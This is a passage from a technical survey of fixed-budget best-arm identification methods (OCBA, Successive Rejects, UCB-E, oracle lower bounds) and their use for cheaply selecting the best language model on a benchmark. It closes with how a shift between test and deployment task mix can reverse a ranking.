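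If A and B were the only candidates, learning the best way to divide the runs between them would gain almost nothing over an equal split. Wu and Zhou show that with two candidates, an equal split always has at least half the decay rate of the best fixed division. A and B have nearly equal standard deviations, so for them the two rates differ by less than 0.1%.

Li and Gao assume known variances, which rules out the freezing described above, and state that the OCBA procedure based on the large-deviations conditions reaches the optimal decay rate. But their proof takes the shares that the procedure ends up with and calculates the error as if someone had fixed them in advance and then drawn new scores. In a real test, the same scores determine both the shares and the averages, so scores that make A look bad also reduce the number of runs it gets. Their result correctly describes where the shares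 end up, but it doesn't give the procedure's own probability of error. They add that the error may fall only polynomially when the user has to estimate the variances.

### Eliminating candidates in rounds

The best-known fixed-budget bandit algorithms set the number of runs in each round beforehand and use the scores only to decide which candidates to drop, which avoids plugging noisy estimates into a formula.

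Jean-Yves Audibert, Sébastien Bubeck and Rémi Munos introduced Successive Rejects in 2010. It has k − 1 phases. In each phase all surviving candidates receive the same number of runs, and the one with the lowest average then drops out. By the end of phase r, each survivor has received a total of

n_r = (N − k) / (ℓ × (k + 1 − r))

runs, rounded up, where ℓ = ½ + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k. The number ℓ grows like log k and makes the total fit the budget. For four candidates and 4,000 runs, ℓ is 1.58 and the cumulative numbers are 631, 842 and 1,262. If D drops out first and C second, D has had 631 runs, C 842, and A and B 1,262 each.

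The guarantee depends on a measure of how hard the candidates are to tell apart. Number them from best to worst, so that δⱼ is the gap of the jth best, and define

H₂ = max over j ≥ 2 of j/δⱼ².

Ruling out a candidate with gap δⱼ takes on the order of 1/δⱼ² runs. The j − 1 better candidates are still being tested at that point and each need as many runs, so the total is about j/δⱼ². H₂ is the largest of these totals.

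To see where the bound comes from, suppose the best candidate drops out in phase r. Only r − 1 candidates have left before it, so at least one of the r worst is still there, and its average is at least as high as the best candidate's. Its gap is at least δⱼ with j = k + 1 − r. For scores between 0 and 1, a reversal of this kind after n runs each has a probability of at most exp(−nδⱼ²). The schedule gives n ≥ (N − k)/(ℓj), so the exponent is at least (N − k)/(ℓH₂) in every phase. Adding up the possible reversals gives

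PICS ≤ ½k(k − 1) exp(−(N − k)/(ℓH₂)),

which is of order exp(−N/(H₂ log k)). The logarithm is the price of preparing for every j without knowing which one is hardest.

In the example, H₂ is 2/0.02² = 5,000, because the comparison with B is the hardest. At 4,000 runs the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative, and it doesn't fall to 5% until about 37,900 runs. But by the normal approximation, the algorithm picks the wrong model about 11% of the time, compared with 14% for the equal split, and it needs no estimate of any gap or variance.

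Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh proposed Sequential Halving in 2013. It divides the budget equally among about log₂ k rounds, splits each round's runs equally among the remaining models, then drops the lower-scoring half. For the four models, the first round gives each 500 runs and the second gives the two finalists 1,000 each. If the company keeps the first-round scores, it chooses wrongly a little over 9% of the time. Sequential Halving does better than Successive Rejects here because two of the four models are close and the other two are well behind. If C were also within a point of A, the first round would more often eliminate the wrong model. According to Komiyama and colleagues, Sequential Halving also has an error bound based on H₂.

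### UCB-E and its tuning parameter

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos also proposed UCB-E, which chooses each run separately. After one run for every candidate, the next run always goes to the candidate with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(a/Nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is its average so far and a is a number the user sets. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the candidate receives runs. A candidate can therefore get the next run because it scores well or because nobody has tested it much. At the end the user chooses the highest average.

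If a is very large, the bonuses outweigh the scores and the runs are split almost equally. If it is too small, the algorithm keeps testing whichever candidate is ahead and neglects the others. The 2010 paper proves an exponential bound for values of a up to (25/36) × (N − k)/H₁, where H₁ is the sum of 1/δᵢ² over all candidates, using the runner-up's gap for the best candidate. The user can't calculate this limit without knowing the gaps, so Komiyama and colleagues describe UCB-E as not universal.

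In the example, H₁ is about 5,300 and the limit is about 0.52. If the averages equalled their true values, setting a to this limit would give roughly 3,390 runs to A, 500 to B, 100 to C and 12 to D. A fixed division in these proportions has a summed error of 0.33, far worse than the equal split's 0.137. With a = 5, nearly ten times the limit, the division is about 2,330, 1,140, 440 and 80, and the summed error is 0.09. So the value the theory supports does badly at this budget, and the company cannot know in advance that 5 would do well.

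### Why no procedure can match the static oracle

These methods all fall short of the static oracle, which uses the true means to divide the budget. For a long time it was unclear whether a better procedure could at least match the oracle's decay rate. Komiyama and colleagues show the difficulty with a simple calculation. If a procedure uses √N runs to estimate the means and allocates the rest based on those estimates, the estimates will be misleading with a probability of about exp(−c√N). For large N, this is far bigger than an error of exp(−RN). So the number of runs used for estimation has to grow in proportion to the budget, while the oracle needs none.

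Track-and-Stop, which Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann introduced in 2016 for the fixed-confidence version, is optimal for every set of candidates as the required confidence approaches certainty. Researchers say that such a problem has a complexity, meaning that each set of candidates has a best attainable rate and one algorithm attains it on all of them. In *Open Problem*, Qin (2022) presented the question of whether the fixed-budget version also has a complexity as unsolved.

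Alexandra Carpentier and Andrea Locatelli had already answered part of this in 2016, when they showed that the log k in the bound for Successive Rejects is unavoidable in the worst case. Their benchmark was the sum of inverse squared gaps, so the result did not directly concern the oracle. Degenne (2023) points out in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that the result also applied only to procedures that choose the candidate with the highest final average. Successive Rejects chooses the last remaining candidate, which may have a lower average than one it dropped earlier.

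Degenne then proved that if fixed-budget selection has a complexity, it must be the static oracle's rate. A complexity exists for two candidates with normal scores of known variance, because the best shares depend only on the standard deviations, but not for two candidates with success-or-failure scores. For more candidates with normal scores, Degenne proved that every algorithm falls short of the oracle on some problem by a factor of at least (3/80) log k, where k is the number of candidates. This factor exceeds 1 only with more than about 380 billion candidates, so the result left every practical case open.

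In July 2026, Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, closed the gap. With three or more candidates, every procedure that finds the best one in the long run has some set of candidates on which its decay rate is at most the oracle's rate divided by

1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed from j = 3 to k.

This leaves at most 85% of the oracle's rate for k = 3, 77% for k = 4 and 55% for k = 10. The theorem covers success-or-failure scores and normal scores with known variance.

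The proof sets up several situations that a procedure can't all prepare for. Let scores be normal with variance 1, and let L be a very large number. In the baseline, candidate 1 has mean 0, candidate 2 has mean −1 and each later candidate j has mean −Lʲ. Let ωᵢ be the share of the runs that the procedure gives to candidate i in the baseline. Goldberger then changes the baseline so that a different candidate is best:

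- In the swap, candidate 1 falls by √L and candidate 2 rises by √L, which puts candidate 2 on top.
- In the jump of candidate j, for each j from 3 to k, only candidate j changes. Its mean rises to Lʲ√L.

Suppose one of these changes has happened, but by chance the scores look like baseline scores. The procedure depends only on the scores, so it divides its runs as in the baseline and wrongly chooses candidate 1. The probability of such scores shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of ωᵢ times half the squared change in candidate i's mean. Runs on candidates whose means have not changed do not add to this rate.

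After the swap, the procedure's rate is therefore at most (ω₁ + ω₂)L/2. The oracle gives nearly all the runs to candidates 1 and 2, the only close pair, and achieves a rate of about L/2, so the procedure gets at most a fraction ω₁ + ω₂ of the oracle's rate. After candidate j jumps, the procedure's rate is at most about ωⱼL²ʲ⁺¹/2. Now j − 1 candidates are almost equally far from the new best candidate, and the rest are much further away. The oracle gives the new best candidate √(j − 1) times as many runs as each of these j − 1 candidates and achieves a rate of about L²ʲ⁺¹/(2(1 + √(j − 1))²), so the procedure gets at most a fraction ωⱼ(1 + √(j − 1))² of the oracle's rate.

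The shares must add up to 1, so raising one of these fractions lowers another. The smallest fraction is therefore largest when all of them are equal, and their common value is one divided by the sum in the theorem. Goldberger extends the result to scores of 0 and 1 by shrinking all the differences until the means are very close together, where other distributions behave almost like normal ones.

The theorem also determines how to interpret the rate stated by Li and Gao. Normal scores with a known, equal variance satisfy their assumptions, so no OCBA procedure's own rate of error can equal the oracle's on every set of candidates.

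A procedure with 77% of the oracle's rate needs about 31% more runs than the oracle to reach the same exponent. But this figure applies to sets of candidates whose gaps differ by enormous factors, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a given procedure loses on models like A to D. It also doesn't guarantee that any procedure reaches 77% everywhere.

### Guarantees that remain

Degenne proves that, for any set of k candidates, an equal split's decay rate is at least 1/k of the oracle's. For four candidates with normal scores of equal variance, the equal split's worst case is 50% of the oracle's rate, so the best possible guarantee of this kind lies between 50% and 77%. Successive Rejects loses at most a factor of order log k, which is a better guarantee than the equal split's when there are many candidates.

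A procedure can sometimes improve on the equal split without ever doing worse. Goldberger cites a 2025 result by Guido Imbens and colleagues, who constructed an elimination algorithm that dominates the equal split in decay rate for three or more candidates with normal scores of equal variance. With two candidates and success-or-failure scores, no procedure dominates the equal split.

Another option is to choose a measure of difficulty and look for the procedure with the best worst-case rate relative to it. Komiyama and colleagues found an algorithm that attains this optimum, but it is almost impossible to compute. They also trained a neural network to approximate a related rule. The network came close to the theoretical limit in tests, but there is no proof that it attains that limit. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, by Komiyama, Jang and Honda, gives a more practical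 successor, Almost Tracking, in closed form. Almost Tracking has a proven guarantee in terms of H₁ and belongs to a class of algorithms that are optimal in the worst case up to a constant factor.

At 4,000 runs, none of the explicit error bounds above helps the company. It can learn more by simulating a procedure on sets of accuracies it considers plausible, without using any of its budget. The simulated error rate is only as accurate as those guesses, and the company should include some sets in which three or four candidates are nearly tied.

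## Using these methods to compare language models

Statisticians designed OCBA and Successive Rejects for independent samples that never run out and all cost the same. A benchmark is a fixed list of items, and every candidate can attempt the same ones. The results form a table with one row per model and one column per item, and a fixed budget pays for only some of the cells. Prices also differ between models, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. These features change how many runs a comparison needs, and since 2024 researchers have developed several methods that take them into account.

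### A finite list of items

Suppose a candidate attempts n randomly chosen items from a list of M, none of them twice. The variance of its average, as an estimate of its score on the whole list, is

(σ²/n) × (M − n)/(M − 1).

If the list has 2,000 items and each candidate attempts its own random 1,000, the second factor halves the variance, and the chance that B overtakes A falls from 14% to 6%. This reduction applies only when comparing the models on those 2,000 items, not on other tasks.

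For agents, part of a score's variance comes from differences between items and part from the agent's own inconsistency. Let pᵢ(x) be candidate i's chance of success on item x. With R runs on each of n items, the variance of its average is

[Var(pᵢ(x)) + E[pᵢ(x)(1 − pᵢ(x))]/R] / n.

Repetition shrinks only the term that contains R. Suppose both terms are 0.08 for A. One run on each of 1,000 items gives a variance of 0.00016, while four runs on each of 250 items give 0.0004, two and a half times as much. New items are therefore a better use of the budget than repeats until they run out. On GAIA's 165 questions, 1,000 runs per candidate would mean about six attempts at each. The average would then have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points as an estimate of A's accuracy on those 165 questions, and about 2.4 points as an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks in general.

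Inconsistency matters less for models that give a single answer to each of many questions. In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, Xie, He and Cao (2026) compared five independently generated sets of answers to GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and PIQA (questions about everyday physics). The spread of accuracies across models hardly changed between sets.

### Testing candidates on the same items

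In the example, every run so far has used a fresh item. If A and B attempt the same items instead, a hard item tends to lower both scores, and some of the noise cancels when the company subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference on one item is

Var(s_A − s_B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2Cov(s_A, s_B).

When each item is scored 0 or 1, the two models' scores differ only on items where exactly one model succeeds. Let u be the share of such items. The squared difference averages u and the difference averages the gap δ, so the variance of the difference is u − δ². In the table, the gap stays at two percentage points and only u changes. The last column gives the number of runs per candidate needed for A to score higher than B 95% of the time.

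| Items | Share on which A and B differ (u) | Variance of the difference | Chance B overtakes A after 1,000 runs each | Runs each for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | – | 0.332 | 13.6% | 2,240 |
| Shared, related only through task length | 31.8% | 0.317 | 13.1% | 2,150 |
| Shared | 20% | 0.200 | 7.8% | 1,350 |
| Shared | 10% | 0.100 | 2.3% | 670 |
| Shared | 6% | 0.060 | 0.5% | 400 |

The smallest possible share for these two models is 6%, because A leads by 5 points on short tasks and B leads by 10 points on long ones. Knowing that two models do poorly on long tasks helps very little, because the large gains require them to succeed and fail on the same individual items. An agent's inconsistency also limits the gain, since running both models on the same items cancels only the variation between items. If inconsistency accounts for half of each model's variance, using the same items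 can remove at most about half of the variance of the difference.

Simulation researchers call testing candidates on the same items common random numbers. The OCBA formula ignores the effect of sharing items because it assumes the candidates' averages are independent. When two candidates have different numbers of runs, the covariance of their averages is Cov(s_A, s_B) multiplied by the number of shared items and divided by N_A × N_B. The division of runs that minimizes the Bonferroni sum gives A 1,734 runs and B 1,744. If these two models differ on 10% of items, sharing reduces B's chance of overtaking A from 7% to 0.4%. D has only 71 runs, so sharing lowers the variance of its comparison with A by at most 4%.

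Successive Rejects suits shared items well because all surviving candidates have the same number of runs at the end of each phase. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in Synchronized Successive Rejects, which gives all the remaining models the same questions. The method has no parameter to tune, and its guarantee improves as the models become more similar. On 15 standard benchmarks it had a lower average error rate than every baseline. It also needed the smallest budget in the worst case to find the best model reliably, and Lyu and colleagues report a possible threefold saving.

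A gain of that size is plausible given the numbers in the example. With 4,000 runs, sharing items lowers the error of Successive Rejects from 11% to about 6% if A and B differ on 20% of items, and to about 1% if they differ on 10%.

A procedure can also choose which models to run on each question. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) describes a way to find the best K models that keeps a list of every set of K that the scores have not yet ruled out. On most questions, it runs only the models that are in the current estimate of the top K but missing from at least one remaining set, or in a remaining set but missing from the estimate. To keep every model's estimate up to date, it runs every model on the tth question with probability 1/√t, or on about 62 of the first 1,000 questions. The guarantee on the error rate is the same as for running every model on every question.

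### Predicting the scores of missing runs

If models succeed and fail on similar items, the scores in a partly filled table help predict the missing ones. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) made early use of this in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*. They applied UCB-E to language models and added a version, UCB-E-LRF, that predicts the missing scores by low-rank factorization. The factorization describes each model and each item by a few numbers, then predicts a score by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. If one number per model and per item were enough, 958 scores would determine all 123,970 cells of a table with 154 models and 805 items.

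UCB-E-LRF starts with a random sample of cells. It then fits the factorization many times, each time leaving out some of the known scores, and treats disagreement between the fits as uncertainty. The next run goes to the model with the highest sum of estimated score and uncertainty, on the item whose prediction is least certain.

Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on six tables, each with 103 to 205 models, prompts or settings. The algorithms found the best option with 5% to 15% of the resources of a full evaluation, while an equal split needed at least 90% of the cells on some tables. Plain UCB-E worked best when the leader was well ahead, and the low-rank version was better when the top options were close. The theorem they cite for UCB-E gives a bound too loose to explain these results. On AlpacaEval, the easiest of the six tables, the bound on the error is above 30,000 even when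 the budget is large enough to fill every cell and identify the best model with certainty.

Predicted scores can be wrong in a systematic way, and averaging them with real ones passes the error on to the final choice. PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues, corrects for this. Suppose a model has not yet attempted m of the M items. PULSE draws one of the m at random, observes the score s, compares it with the prediction ŝ and estimates the model's mean as

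(1/M) × [sum of observed scores + λ × sum of predicted scores + m × (s − λŝ)],

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the new item is a random one of the m, the last term equals, on average, the sum of s − λŝ over all of them. The predictions cancel, and the expected value is the true mean however bad they are.

A single estimate of this kind is very noisy. Suppose a model has succeeded on 80 of 100 items, the predictions for the other 900 add up to 702, and λ is 1. If the next item has a predicted score of 0.9, a success gives an estimate of 0.872 and a failure gives −0.028. PULSE therefore averages the estimates over all its steps, and in the experiments it made 64 runs per step. With the best λ, the variance is at most 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, so a correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve it.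 The best λ depends on unseen scores, so PULSE approximates it from earlier ones and lowers it when the predictions are poor.

The data covered 4,400 models on six benchmarks with 21,500 questions in total. Tolochinsky and colleagues fitted each question's parameters on the older half of the models and searched for the best of the 2,200 newer ones. They also used 1,000 strong models to build problems of varying difficulty, setting the gap between the top two at about one, two or three percentage points. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worse than both on every problem and at every budget.

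This last result is hard to reconcile with the success of UCB-E-LRF, which also uses uncorrected predictions. One difference is that UCB-E-LRF chooses the items whose predicted scores are most uncertain, whereas the uncorrected version of PULSE draws items at random. The two groups also used different models and benchmarks, so we can't tell from these results whether choosing items carefully can make up for biased predictions.

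A company with four models and a new private test would gain less from PULSE, which learned about its test items from the complete results of thousands of older models. A new test has no such history. The finite-sample guarantee doesn't help much either, because for 1,000 models, a two-point gap and half a million runs, its bound on the error is above 1 however good the predictions are. The solid theoretical result is that bad predictions can't bias the averages.

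*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly uses predictions to help decide which prompts people judge when they choose between two models' answers. The test keeps a running total of the evidence for each model and stops when either total crosses a threshold. The chance of returning the worse model is at most a preset α, even if the predictions are useless. With this fixed-confidence guarantee, the number of judgments needed is not known in advance.

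### Runs at different prices

Measuring the budget in runs makes sense only if runs cost about the same. Xie and colleagues compiled prices for 152 models on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, and the most expensive model costs about 680 times as much per item as the cheapest.

When two candidates are tested on separate items, the best way to split a fixed budget is to give each a number of runs proportional to σ/√c, where σ is the standard deviation of its scores and c is its price per run. If A costs four times as much per run as B and their scores have the same standard deviation, B should get twice as many runs. This lowers the variance of the difference by only 10% compared with equal numbers of runs. When the candidates share items, the two-to-one split leaves half of B's runs without a matching run from A, and equal numbers give a lower variance once the correlation between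 the two models' scores exceeds 0.25. In the example, models that differ on 20% of items have a correlation of about 0.4.

GittinsEval, the method of Xie and colleagues, takes price into account when choosing each run. It uses the Gittins index, which measures how worthwhile it is to continue testing a candidate. If the company could test only this candidate, or stop at any time and take another model of known accuracy α, the index would be the smallest α at which stopping is at least as good as paying for more runs. The index is high for a candidate that looks good, has had few runs or is cheap to test. GittinsEval always tests the candidate with the highest index, and it signals that testing should stop when that candidate has already attempted every item.

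If the company wants an answer earlier, GittinsEval recommends the candidate with the highest score, which is the estimated mean minus one standard deviation. Every candidate starts with a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that succeeds on 7 of its first 8 items has an estimated mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so its score is 0.58. A model that succeeds on 56 of 80 items has a lower estimated mean, 0.69, but its standard deviation is also smaller, so its score is 0.63 and GittinsEval would recommend it.

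To weigh accuracy against money, the user must choose an exchange rate. Xie and colleagues treat 100 runs, each priced at one unit, as worth one percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, 4,000 runs would have to improve accuracy by 40 points to justify their cost. A company that expects its model to handle millions of tasks should value accuracy far more highly.

GittinsEval was tested on GSM8K, PIQA, AlpacaEval and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam questions. Each MMLU subject had 1,500 candidates, from 15 models with 100 prompt templates each. GittinsEval often came close to the best candidate's accuracy after spending 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation, and its stopping rule typically ended the test at 1% to 10% of that cost. At small budgets on MMLU, it clearly outperformed UCB-E and Synchronized Successive Rejects, neither of which accounts for prices. Bayesian optimization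 methods, which learn from similarities between settings, sometimes did slightly better on subjects with few questions.

The measure here is expected opportunity cost, not PCS. Many of the 1,500 candidates are nearly tied, so a method that rarely picks the best one can still lose almost nothing. The settings somewhat favoured GittinsEval. Xie and colleagues chose the exchange rate and batch sizes using the same benchmarks, and the stronger of their two versions took its prior from the complete results, which a user would not have.

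The percentages depend heavily on the number of weak candidates. On GSM8K, with 122 candidates and 1,000 questions, 1% to 2% of a full evaluation is 1,220 to 2,440 runs. With four models and 1,000 questions, it is 40 to 80 runs, too few for any method to tell A from B.

GittinsEval also has a proof of optimality, but for a stricter problem in which the company may only choose a model that has attempted every item. The proof also assumes that batch averages are normally distributed and that models are independent. Because of the independence assumption, the method gains nothing from testing models on the same items, which Xie and colleagues list as an area for improvement.

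### Rankings that matter most at the top

Some evaluators want to publish a ranking but care mainly about its top places. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for human evaluation of machine translation, where each run takes an annotator's time. The paper measures success by a weighted version of Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong one. Each pair's weight is proportional to 1/(rank₁² × rank₂²). With four models, swapping the top two lowers the measure from 1 to slightly below zero, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.97.

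Their simplest rule tests each model with a probability proportional to 1/rank, using the current ranking. If all models' scores have equal variance, these shares minimize the sum of the variances of the models' estimated mean scores, weighted by 1/rank². The rule ignores the gaps between the models' scores. With the correct ranking in the example, it would give 1,920 runs to A, 960 to B, 640 to C and 480 to D, and B would overtake A 11% of the time, compared with 14% under an equal split and 7% under a division that takes the gaps into account. In practice, A and B would often swap places during the test, which would even out their shares.

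A second rule, confusion minimization, does use gaps and variances. It gives the next run to the model for which one more score would most increase the weighted certainty about the order. This resembles OCBA, but the goal is to get the whole ranking right.

Zouhar and colleagues replayed 37 evaluation campaigns held between 2023 and 2025 at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The campaigns averaged 15 systems and 570 items, with 290,000 human scores in total. Averaged over budgets, the weighted τ was 0.924 for an equal split, 0.951 for sampling by 1/rank, 0.950 for confusion minimization and 0.949 for Successive Rejects. A greedy rule that could look up all the scores in advance also reached 0.951, so the three alternatives to an equal split left little room for improvement, and the choice among them made little difference.

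The order of the items mattered more. When the easiest items came first, sampling by 1/rank fell to 0.849, below the 0.873 of the equal split. The models with few runs had seen only easy items, so their averages were too high compared with the others'. Zouhar and colleagues reduced this error by treating each score as the sum of a model's quality and an item's difficulty, and using those estimates to fill in the missing scores before averaging. This raised the result to 0.903. When hard items came first, with priority also given to items that take little time to judge, the same correction gave 0.962, better than any result with random order.

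The organizers of WMT 2026 adopted adaptive sampling for their live human evaluation. In a live test, annotators see increasingly good translations as weak systems drop out, and they may become stricter, which would make early and late scores no longer comparable. Tests on replayed data can't reveal this risk.

### Choosing which items to label

In other projects the models' answers are cheap and the correct answers are expensive, for example because a specialist has to write them. The company can then run every candidate on every item and pay for correct answers to only some of them. If models A and B give the same answer to a question, knowing the correct answer doesn't help compare them. Suppose exactly one of the two is right on 10% of items. Comparing them with 95% reliability takes about 670 items, but only about 67 of these affect the result. The company can't identify those 67 in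 advance, because two different answers may both be wrong, but it doesn't need correct answers for the items on which the models agree.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to many models and to answers that are only partly alike. Its method, SELECT-LLM, tracks the probability that each model is the best. It chooses the next item to label by finding the one whose answers have the lowest average similarity, weighting each pair of models, including each model paired with itself, by the product of their probabilities. Suppose four models are equally likely to be best and two answers count as either identical or different. The average is 1 if all four agree, 0.5 if they split two against two and 0.25 if all four differ, so SELECT-LLM labels the item on which all differ. It then raises each model's probability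 according to how close its answer was to the label.

On 23 datasets with 156 models in total, SELECT-LLM needed up to 81.8% fewer labels to find the best model than the strongest of five other strategies. The labels are good for choosing a model, but a model's average over the labeled items doesn't estimate its accuracy on the whole pool, because those items are not a random sample.

LLM Selector, an earlier system from the same group, replaces reference answers with judgments about which of two answers is better. It compares every candidate with a single baseline model, which keeps the number of comparisons down (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025, *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*). *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) instead allows comparisons between any two of 16 candidates, or 120 possible pairs. Its adaptive design reached a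 probability of correct selection (PCS) close to 1 after a few thousand simulated comparisons.

LLM Selector uses crude automatic judges to help pick the next item. These judges rate answers higher when their word sequences resemble those of the other candidates. On six benchmarks with 151 models, the method reduced the number of judgments needed to find the best model by up to 58.33%, and the number needed to find a model within one percentage point of the best win rate by up to 59.62%.

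Neither system saves any model runs. At GAIA's highest price of about $17 per question, running every candidate on every item would account for most of the cost, and Synchronized Successive Rejects or GittinsEval would reduce that cost. For a medical test with short answers and expensive experts, SELECT-LLM would be the better choice.

### Best on the list at hand

All of these results concern which model is best on a particular list of test items. Zhou et al. and Tolochinsky et al. both define a model's true mean as its average over the benchmark. Zouhar et al. compare their rankings with the ranking from the complete human scores. Xie et al. name the mean over an underlying distribution of tasks as their main target, but measure lost accuracy against the full benchmark. SELECT-LLM defines the best model as the one with the highest average over a sample of 200 to 1,000 items.

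The best model on a test list may not be the best over the tested distribution, even if the list is a fair sample of it. Suppose A and B differ on 10% of items and A scores two percentage points higher over the whole distribution. B would still score higher about 2% of the time on a random list of 1,000 items, and about one time in five on a list of 165, the length of GAIA. In those cases, a procedure that reliably identifies the best model on the list would choose B, and a larger budget for runs on that list would make it more likely to do so.

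The definition does fit one use that the LLM Selector and SELECT-LLM papers describe, where the pool is exactly the set of queries the chosen model has to answer. A company that has collected all its customers' requests for the month can treat the best model on that pool as the best model for answering them.

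## What a shift does to the guarantee

Most companies choose a model to handle future requests. Suppose 40% of customers' tasks are long, compared with 20% in the test, and each model's accuracy on each type of task is the same as in the test.

| Candidate | Accuracy at 20% long tasks (test) | Accuracy at 40% long tasks (deployment) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
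| C | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

B is now the best choice, by one percentage point, but the test still favours A.

### Converging on the wrong candidate

A procedure that finds the best candidate in the long run finds the one that is best under the test distribution P. If a different candidate is best under the deployment distribution Q, the procedure selects it only when it errs under P. The chance of selecting the candidate that is best under Q is therefore at most the probability of incorrect selection (PICS) under P, which tends to zero as the budget grows.

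With 1,000 runs per model, B beats A in the test about 14% of the time, and the company then deploys the right model by luck. With 10,000 runs per model, this happens 0.03% of the time. Better methods, like bigger budgets, make the wrong choice more likely. With 4,000 runs in total, dividing the runs better among the models and testing them on the same items can together cut B's chance of beating A to 0.4%.

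Dividing the runs differently can't solve this, because the test scores don't depend on which tasks customers bring. A procedure that selects A with probability p on this test does so whether the deployed share of long tasks is 20%, where A is the right choice, or 40%, where B is. It is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it is right at most half the time. The company needs some information about Q, such as a count of long tasks among its customers' requests, to reweight the scores.

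In simulation research, the counterpart of the task mix is the input distribution, such as the pattern of customer demand that drives a simulated warehouse. *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty* (Wu and Zhou, 2019) defines the perturbation region as the set of input parameters under which the true best option no longer ranks first. If the simulation uses parameters from this region, even an infinite number of runs leads to the wrong choice. When the true share of long tasks is 40%, the perturbation region consists of all tests in which less than a third of the tasks are long.

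### A condition for the ranking to survive

The company can work out how large a shift A's lead would survive. Let d(x) be A's expected score on item x minus B's. A's lead is the average of d(x), weighted by how often each item occurs, so the change in the lead is

Δ(P) − Δ(Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] × d(x).

The total variation distance, TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, is the amount of probability that has to move from some items to others to turn P into Q. Moving probability hurts A most when it goes from the items with the highest d to those with the lowest. Each unit moved then costs A the full range of d, so

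|Δ(P) − Δ(Q)| ≤ (max d − min d) × TV(P,Q).

If A's tested lead over every rival is larger than the bound for that rival, A is still the best candidate under Q.

In the example, d depends only on task type. A leads B by 5 points on short tasks and trails by 10 on long ones, so the range of d is 0.15. Deployment shifts 20 percentage points of probability from short tasks to long ones, so TV is 0.2. The lead can therefore change by at most 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and here it changes by the full amount, from +0.02 to −0.01. The ranking reverses once 0.15 × TV exceeds 0.02, which happens when TV passes 0.133 and long tasks make up more than one third of the mix.

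| Rival | A's lead on short tasks | A's lead on long tasks | Range of d | A's tested lead | Tested lead ÷ range | Share of long tasks at which the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 33% |
| C | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 80% |
| D | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | never |

The bound ignores the direction of the shift. A deployment with no long tasks is also at a distance of 0.2 from the test, and there A's lead grows to 5 points. So a shift that exceeds the bound may or may not reverse the ranking. The same calculation limits the company's loss from a reversal to the bound minus the tested lead, which here is 0.03 − 0.02, or one percentage point.

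The range of 0.15 depends on knowing each model's accuracy by type, and on long tasks in deployment resembling those in the test. If the company knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1, d could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the range is 2 and the bound is 0.40. A's lead over B could then be anywhere from −0.38 to +0.42, and even its 20-point lead over D could be reversed. A would be guaranteed to stay ahead of B only if the TV were below 0.01, meaning that fewer than one task in a hundred had changed.

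Item-level results narrow this somewhat. Suppose both models behave consistently, A alone solves 6% of the test items, B alone solves 4%, and they score the same on the rest. In the worst deployment at a distance of 0.2, items that only B solves would replace every item that only A solves, plus tied items making up another 14% of the test. A would then trail by 24 points. This is better than 38 but still a large change, because tasks that are rare in the test may be common in deployment.

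A's lead has to cover sampling error as well as the shift. Suppose the company expects a TV of at most 0.05. The shift could then reduce A's 2-point lead by up to 0.75 points, leaving 1.25 points for sampling error. The company would need about 5,740 runs per model, instead of 2,240 without a shift, to have a 95% chance that A's observed lead falls no more than 1.25 points below its true lead. It also has to estimate the range of d. With 1,000 runs per model, only about 200 are on long tasks, so B's ten-point lead there has a 95% margin of error of 9.5 points.

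### Shifts that affect every candidate equally

Harder tasks in deployment do not by themselves change the ranking. If d is the same on every item, its range is zero, and no change in the mix can alter the lead. A shift that lowers every model's accuracy by ten points leaves all the gaps unchanged. If it halves every accuracy, the gaps halve too, but the order stays the same. The ranking in the example reverses because long tasks reduce A's accuracy more than B's.

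In *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, Song and Nelson write the mean of simulated option i under the wrong distribution as its true mean plus an error bᵢ. The error in comparing options i and j is then bᵢ − bⱼ. If every option has the same error, it cancels and the user can ignore it.

They illustrate the point with four inventory policies. All four reorder when stock falls below 20 units, but they restock to 50, 55, 60 and 65 units respectively. When mean daily demand is 26, restocking to 55 is cheapest, and it remains cheapest if the simulation uses a demand of 25 or 27. At 24, restocking to 50 looks cheapest, and at 28, restocking to 60 does. The ranking changes because a wrong estimate of demand changes the four costs by different amounts. Restocking to 65 isn't cheapest at any of these values, so the user can rule it out without knowing the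 exact demand.

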